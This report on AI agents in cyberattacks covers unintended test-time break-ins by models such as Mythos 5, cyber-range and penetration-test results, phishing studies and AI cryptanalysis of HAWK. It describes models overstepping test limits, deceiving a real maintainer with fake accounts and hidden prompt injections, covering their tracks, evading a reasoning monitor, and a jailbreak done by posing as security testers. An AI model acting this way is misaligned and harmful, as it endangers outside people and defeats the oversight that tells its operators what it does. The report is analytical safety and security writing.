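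Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The prompt didn't add a second layer, because it said "You do not have internet access" without instructing the model to stay offline. Once that statement was false, it gave the model a reason to doubt what it saw. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

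### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic said it should not have used Claude's writing to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

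The case for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual results that the model had received during the incident to separate copies of it, without the rest of the record. The copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made the model attack less often.

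More direct interventions worked better. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish. A reminder to stay within the listed systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder.

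Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, about whether it had permission. When asked at various points in the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. Stronger evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, while a notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%.

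The July report had also described the research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Cryptography appears in these records mainly as evidence that the models were on the real internet, which they explained away. A fake internet should not be able to produce a genuine certificate for a well-known site. The research model found that a certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the published one, but still concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Mythos 5 failed to recognise genuine certificate authorities and took that as a sign of a simulation. The signatures were valid in both cases.

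To measure how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

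These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because a second AI ran each simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also stated, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative. Anthropic partly explains Mythos 5's poor results by how it was trained. The company had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

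### An AI that put pressure on a software maintainer

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, is the clearest case of an AI trying to deceive a particular person without being told to. It began on 25 July 2026, while AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

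In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change with malware hidden in it, and created fake accounts to support the change. The Record reports that it also emailed the developers under false names. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and said it had included the malicious part by accident. It then posted more endorsements from its fake accounts, timed to look independent. It wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

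The agent also tried to deceive other AI systems by leaving hidden instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to read and follow them, a technique called prompt injection. A maintainer who would never run a stranger's program might have a coding assistant that would, so an attacker can sometimes deceive the assistant instead of the maintainer.

None of it worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its staff learned of the attack because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

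Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, one agent vetoed another's idea of emailing a dataset's owner. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents in its four incidents, whereas in the UK tests one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

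The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

### How much evidence it took to stop the attack

AISI's researchers later tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). When the record of a long task outgrows an agent's memory, the agent writes itself a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection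 to the test. The agent then continued the task in a simulation, where it could do no harm.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked even though it would usually answer, if asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked even when they acknowledged the harm if asked, though less consistently. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

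Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of its answers about this, it cited the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of bad argument across the models, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

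They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the agent had already failed by permitted means. The results look very different from Anthropic's for the same models:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
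| Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

A dash means there is no figure. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic also counted earlier steps such as faking an identity, so AISI's rates should be lower. But the hundredfold gap between the two rates for Mythos 5.1 suggests that they also depend heavily on how the testers set up the simulation. Mythos 5 came first by a wide margin in both sets of tests, so that result is more reliable than the rates themselves.

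The newer Claude models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising tests. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, and the newer models raised it much more often. In 89% of runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to the real internet.

When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't send email or get past GitHub's captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The other models more often reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Sign-up checks therefore sometimes stopped the first three models when their own judgement should have. These checks will protect less as models get better at passing them.

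Real break-ins have also involved models from Meta and Google. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August statement from Meta about an outside firm's test in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model entered another company's systems. Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration in the test, the same kind of error that put Claude online. They also cite Google's confirmation in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. OpenAI also published notices about two further incidents in September, one of which involved RubyGems, a public software registry like PyPI.

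### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few attempts succeeded. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and used the credentials it found to gain further access. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from scouting to exploitation.

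The operators first had to use social engineering on Claude itself, because its training would normally lead it to refuse. They posed as employees of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The models in the 2026 incidents came to a similar false belief, that they were in an authorised exercise, though nobody had set out to mislead them.

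The 80% to 90% figure comes from Anthropic. Security researchers complained that the company had published none of the technical traces others would need to check its account. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes made up credentials or presented public information as secret, so the operators still had to verify its results.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group apparently after money. Over about five weeks, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic in and out of a network, so whoever takes one over is well placed to attack everything behind it. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. They directed the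 operation and used commercial AI services to write the tools and plan the steps.

Amazon noticed that the attacker, who in its judgement had limited technical ability, tended to give up on well-defended networks and move on to easier ones. Like the attacker in the earlier arithmetic, this one could use any victim and so benefited from having many potential targets. AI increased the number of potential targets but did not get the attacker past defences that were in good order.

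### The footholds side by side

| Case | How the agents got online | How they got in, or tried to | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | Zero-days | Leaked tokens and flaws in data processing | Set the test |
| Opus 4.7 | Open path | Basic weaknesses in a company's systems | Set the test |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Open path | A malicious package, then leaked credentials | Set the test |
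| Internal research model | Open path | Exposed credentials and SQL injection | Set the test |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Open path | A password in a file | Set the test |
| Mythos 5, UK test | Access allowed | Fake identities and malicious code, without success | Set the test |
| Espionage, 2025 | Access allowed | Software flaws and collected credentials | Chose targets and approved main steps |
| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Access allowed | Exposed login pages and weak passwords | Directed the operation |

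In seven of the eight cases, the agents or the people directing them collected or used somebody's credentials. In the eighth, the UK test, the attack failed at the first barrier. This fits Verizon's finding that credentials matter more over a whole breach than at the moment of entry. Only one case included a serious attempt to deceive people, a much smaller share than in the breach statistics, but we can't estimate a rate from eight cases chosen because they made news.

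No step in these accounts required cryptanalysis. This evidence is better than a breach report in one respect, because the developers have a record of nearly everything their agents did, which would include any work on forging a login. Someone would still have to look for that work, and Anthropic's large scan looked for internet access instead.

All six unintended cases came from hacking tests, which affects the methods that appear. A network exercise rewards finding a way in quickly, and Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an agent has little reason to research ways to break a cipher. Anthropic also notes that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will turn up.

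The rate of unintended break-ins varied widely between tests. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, because the developers' filters against hacking were off in both sets of tests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also found that a monitor reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, the share it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

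Most of what is known about these incidents comes from organisations with a reason to play them down. Anthropic's first account was too generous to its models and missed one incident, although the company corrected both errors itself within weeks. It has released a lightly redacted record of the PyPI attack and given METR wide access for an independent review. But it has not named the organisations whose systems Claude entered, so outsiders can't compare its account with the victims' logs, as they could after the attack on Hugging Face.

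## Controlled tests of AI agents against networks and against people

Researchers who run a controlled test can repeat the attack, count the failures and publish the conditions. Outsiders usually can't repeat a real break-in, and companies that disclose one choose what to reveal. But researchers also decide which methods the attacker can use. Network tests usually have no employees to deceive, and phishing experiments stop before anyone's computer is in danger, so an agent in a test seldom has all the options of a real intruder.

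### Simulated company networks

AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for an AI agent to attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Its builders included a 32-step attack route, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

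In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

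AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts each is a small sample, and the newer of two equally good models would still lead by at least six to three about 18% of the time.

Long routes also magnify small differences in skill. If an agent gets through each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it finishes all 32 with probability

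q³².

An agent that completes each step 96.3% of the time finishes the range 30% of the time, and one that completes each step 98.4% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. This calculation is rough because real agents can retry a step, but it helps explain how AI models went from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within months.

Weaker models stall earlier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan. In the second case, better software around the model might be enough to get it past that step.

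AISI also measures progress on shorter tasks that each test one skill. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, so the tasks can no longer measure how good the best models are.

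The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in other ways. They had no defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Every attempt also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI designed its next major test, Zero Energy, to be much harder. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed Windows networks, a dedicated computer for administrators and protective software on its machines. It signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its builders left no deliberate way in. SpecterOps, a security firm, worked on the range with AISI, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

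The agents started without a login and had to take control of the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
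| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only 5% of the time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. It was $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

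AISI said that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents' work drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. An agent has to understand cryptography even to notice a faulty check, so this need not mean that the agents broke a cipher. A mathematical break in a standard cipher would have been the main news of the test.

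The agents' goal was to obtain the stored digest of the research administrator's password. On many Windows networks, an intruder can log in with the digest itself, so copying it from a machine is enough. The intruder doesn't need to reverse the hash function to recover the password.

The range also had an error in a router's settings, which let the agents pass as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the agents effectively started with a foothold in the network. They still had to defeat the hardened services behind the router, so the mistake doesn't explain the whole result. But the network had an unintended path through it even though specialists had built it to be secure and a government agency had checked the design, a level of care few companies match.

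Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The protective software ran automatically, with nobody watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. This matters because the agents' goal was a stored credential. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

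The test was harder in some ways because Zero Energy had none of the employees, cloud accounts and forgotten old machines that a real company has, which are the weaknesses intruders most often exploit.

A few researchers have begun to add defences that react. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents altered their malicious code to get past protective software on the machines they attacked. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which the same AI attacker faces a network with and without AI defenders, so any difference in the results comes from the defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive software, and this kind of defence looks better in a simulation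 because no employees need the ports it closes.

### A live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested both groups on a real network of about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals each received an account with a student's permissions and $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. The AI agents worked from the same kind of computer as the professionals.

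The researchers compared existing agents with their own, ARTEMIS. It is a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and instructions. One model plans the work and hands tasks to others, and a separate part of the program checks each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and another combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 1 for a trivial one. These are seven of the 15 entries in the ranking:

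| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
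| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The one who beat it had explored the outside of the network before the official start. The scoring rewards difficult exploits, though a real intruder would prefer easy ones. The mixed version still came second when scored on severity alone.

Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for the AI agent with about $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5. It beat five of the ten professionals, but nearly half of its reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional.

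The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, which stopped after less than two hours. Claude Code refused the task, but the same underlying Claude model did it without refusing when run in ARTEMIS. Whether a model refuses to hack may therefore depend on software that an attacker can replace.

The professionals got in through SQL injection, outdated server-management software, and default or weak passwords, all of them familiar weaknesses. They then used credentials they found to get further into the network. All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator-level access or the equivalent. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two people noticed, so there were probably more that nobody found. Breach statistics give little information about misconfigurations, but these results suggest that a large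 organisation with monthly scans and strict rules on updates still has many.

ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that a web page gave remote control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, reported only minor faults on the same page and moved on. It also reported logging in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page.

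Another missed weakness was a mail server that would sign and send email for anyone who connected to it, without a login. An intruder could use it to send forged messages with genuine signatures, without breaking the signature scheme or stealing the key.

To test whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill to exploit the weaknesses it had missed, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each at least once. It found the mail server's fault with any of the three most generous hints, but the SQL injection only with the most generous one. Its main difficulty was noticing the weaknesses, which is probably easier to fix than an inability to exploit them.

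One old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to connect to it. The professionals who tried gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool set to ignore the invalid certificate, then exploited the server.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The experiment was shorter than a professional test, which usually lasts one or two weeks, and a sample of ten people is too small for firm statistical conclusions. The rules also banned phishing, so the experiment couldn't show whether the people or the agents would have chosen to deceive somebody. The models are now more than a year old, so a repeat with newer ones would probably favour the agents even more.

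AISI has since run a smaller exercise of this kind on its own research platform. Its staff spent two weeks using advanced models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy, and they found and fixed several real ones, even though a security institute had presumably been careful already.

### Whether unknown flaws are becoming cheap

Misconfigurations have been easier to exploit than zero-days because an intruder only has to find them, whereas exploiting a zero-day used to require rare expertise. The best recent models have that expertise. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. Neither result gives a discovery rate, which would require the number of failed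 attempts and their cost.

The number of fixes is indirect evidence that finding flaws has become easier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, fixed more than 1,000 in one month. Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in all of 2025. The two numbers measure different things, since many of the fixed flaws would have been useless to an intruder, but even a small useful fraction would add a lot to the supply of exploitable flaws.

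Whether a zero-day takes less effort per break-in than a misconfiguration depends on how many targets it opens. If checking one machine takes effort c, and a fraction p of machines have an exploitable misconfiguration, each break-in through a misconfiguration takes about c/p. If finding a zero-day takes effort F, and it works against N useful targets, each break-in takes about F/N, plus the small effort of using it.

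Suppose checking a machine costs one cent and one machine in 1,000 is open. Each break-in then costs $10. A zero-day that costs $10,000 to find and opens 5,000 useful machines costs only $2 per machine, but against a single target it costs the full $10,000. So an attacker who will accept any victim might already do better with a flaw in a popular product, while an attacker with one target needs F, the cost of finding the flaw, to fall.

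Zero Energy is evidence that F is falling. GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through a hardened network for $168, whereas RAND found zero-days on sale in 2024 for $10,000 to $2.5 million. The comparison is loose because the $168 bought a way through one simulated network, and the same method might not work anywhere else. Some of the flaws may also not have been zero-days, since the software lacked recent updates. The agents had no internet access to look up recently published flaws, but they could have learned of some in training.

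Even so, this weakens the best reason for a misaligned AI to try cryptanalysis, which is that a single hardened system might leave no other way in. If agents can find new flaws in such a system for a few hundred dollars, the AI would compare the cost of forging the system's signatures with that amount, not with the price of a human expert's zero-day.

Defenders can search for flaws with the same models, and they appear to be doing so, given the record number of fixes. But publishing a fix reveals that a flaw exists. Verizon found that owners took a median of 43 days to install fixes completely, even for flaws that attackers were known to exploit. If software makers publish thousands of fixes and owners install them no faster, the first effect will be many more known but unpatched vulnerabilities, which are easier to exploit than zero-days.

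### Messages written by AI

Deception is harder to test because experimenting on employees without their knowledge could harm them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined emails that AI tailored to individuals using their public social media posts. The researchers decided against sending the emails to their targets, citing "substantial ethical concerns", and instead asked volunteers how suspicious the emails looked.

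One group saw three AI-written phishing emails, and the other saw three real ones from a database that companies and investigators share. Both groups also saw two harmless emails as controls, because a volunteer who distrusts every email will distrust those too. The comparison is probably biased in the AI's favour. Real phishing emails enter a shared database only after somebody has recognised them, so the most convincing human-written ones may be missing.

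*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked volunteers how they would respond to AI-written phishing messages. In 36.9% of the 1,436 ratings collected, the volunteer chose to open the link. Volunteers rated how convincing the messages were at 60 out of 100 on average, but they disagreed widely (the standard deviation was 30).

The messages had four levels of personalisation. Each extra level raised the odds of choosing the link by an estimated 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. Three increases of 28% roughly double the odds:

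1.28³ ≈ 2.1.

A person with a 30% chance of choosing the link at the lowest level would therefore have about a 47% chance at the highest. The highest level differed most clearly from the lowest. Messages at the second level seemed more convincing than those at the lowest, but the gain was small enough to be chance. Personal details help, then, but an attacker may need quite a lot of them. Collecting them for thousands of people used to be too much work, but AI makes this kind of work easy.

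All of these messages were AI-written, so the experiment can't show whether AI is better at phishing than people. The 36.9% also reflects only what volunteers said they would do. Real employees are busier and more distracted than volunteers, which could make them click more often. They also have email filters and employers who warn them, which should make them click less often. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

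### Phone calls, and what happens after a click

After clicking a link in a phishing email, the victim usually still has to type a password, and a second login check may then stop the intruder. In other attacks the victim changes a system directly, for example when a help-desk clerk resets a password or a maintainer accepts malicious code. Experiments on email ratings don't measure whether either kind of attack succeeds.

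*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) came closer to measuring a real loss. ("Vishing" means voice phishing.) Volunteers played employees of a company and received a mixture of public and sensitive information about it. AI callers then phoned them and tried to get the sensitive part. The volunteers didn't know that the callers were automated or what the callers wanted. To test whether warnings made people more careful, the researchers used four groups, each warned more strongly than the last about revealing information to strangers.

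By 2024, software could hold such a conversation without a human operator. But the volunteers were guarding a fictional company's secrets and risked nothing by giving them away. They also had no colleague to ask and no procedure for calling back, both of which protect a real help desk. The experiment can show how people respond to a persuasive caller and a warning, but not how often a real employee would give up a working password.

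A simple calculation shows why the later stages matter. Suppose an AI writes to 200 employees. If 10% click, a fifth of those type their passwords, and a second login check stops half of the resulting attempts, each message has a 1% chance of success. Treating the employees as independent, the chance of getting at least one working login is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If AI's better writing doubles the share of staff who click, the attacker's chance against the whole staff rises only to about 98%, because ordinary phishing was already likely to work against so many people. Against one particular person, the same improvement doubles the attacker's chance, from 1% to 2%. A stronger second login check that stopped 99% of the attempts would cut the attacker's chance against the whole staff to about 4%, or 8% with the better writing.

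The calculation also suggests one reason why phishing's share of breaches hardly changed in Verizon's data even though AI writes persuasive messages. It assumes that no employee reports the message and warns the others, and all these figures would be lower if someone did.

To carry out a complete deception, an AI has to choose a person, research them, invent an identity, keep a conversation going and use whatever it gets. The experiments test these steps separately. Mythos 5 tried all of them unaided when it pressured the software maintainer, and it failed, but one failure against a careful maintainer is weak evidence.

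### How the tests compare with real attacks

AI agents exploited ordinary weaknesses in both the tests and the incidents. On the university network, both people and agents exploited default passwords, outdated software and careless settings. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models that reached real systems during the summer's tests got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

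GPT-6.2 Astra did original research to get through Zero Energy, and OpenAI's agents exploited several zero-days in July, but there is little sign of criminals using AI for new techniques like these. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

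Criminals may have no reason to try anything harder, in which case those with better models will mostly exploit the weaknesses they already use, only faster. Zero Energy had no careless employees or forgotten servers, so the agents had to do research, but most real victims have weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

Criminals may also lack the best models. The NCSC says attackers are combining hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if that gap holds, models of similar ability will be free to download between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. If lack of access is holding criminals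 back, zero-days should become noticeably more common in breach reports soon after such models are released.

Deception is the other large difference. Voice phishing began 23% of Mandiant's cloud cases, but agents in the unintended incidents rarely tried to deceive anyone. Those incidents grew out of hacking tests, so they don't show that AI agents prefer to attack software. An experiment that let an agent choose among attacking a well-defended server, a simulated help desk and a weak signature scheme would be much better evidence.

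The network tests also provide less evidence about how agents gain a foothold than about what they can do afterwards. The Last Ones starts inside the network, the university gave the professionals accounts, and the router mistake in Zero Energy put the agents most of the way in. An attacker would normally get this access through a stolen password or a deceived employee. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, which should show how much harder it is for an agent to get in than to move around once inside.

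## What AI has achieved against cryptography

Nobody has reported an AI agent defeating a cipher in a real break-in or a network test. In the second half of 2026, however, AI models produced serious cryptanalysis when people asked for it. Claude weakened a proposed signature standard and helped set a factoring record. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography already in use. No published result would yet let an intruder forge a signature or read a connection that follows current standards.

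### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a contest for additional post-quantum signatures that NIST opened in 2022, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a way to calculate a HAWK signing key from the public verification key with much less computation than before.

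HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Rotating a grid keeps its shape but changes its coordinates, which can make the grid very hard to recognise. Roughly, HAWK's verification key describes a rotated copy of a simple grid, and the signing key is the rotation that aligns the copy with the original.

Mythos shortened the search for HAWK's key by finding a symmetry in its lattice, meaning a movement that leaves the grid looking the same, as a quarter turn does with squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find the right kind of symmetry could use it to attack a scheme like HAWK, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

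For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected cost fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a saving of

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times.

At a billion operations a second, 2⁶⁴ operations take 585 years and 2³⁸ take less than five minutes. The steps of a real attack are slower, but the demonstration code still recovers a key within hours. HAWK's designers had published this small version only as a target for cryptanalysts.

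Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size. Bits of security are exponents, so halving them reduces the work needed to break a scheme to its square root. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴. The drop from 64 bits to 38 is a little less than half, probably because the halving describes how the work grows with key size and leaves out fixed overheads. Anthropic says larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack.

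Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK appealed mainly because it was more efficient than its rivals. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model use. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of Mythos worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work and persuaded the first.

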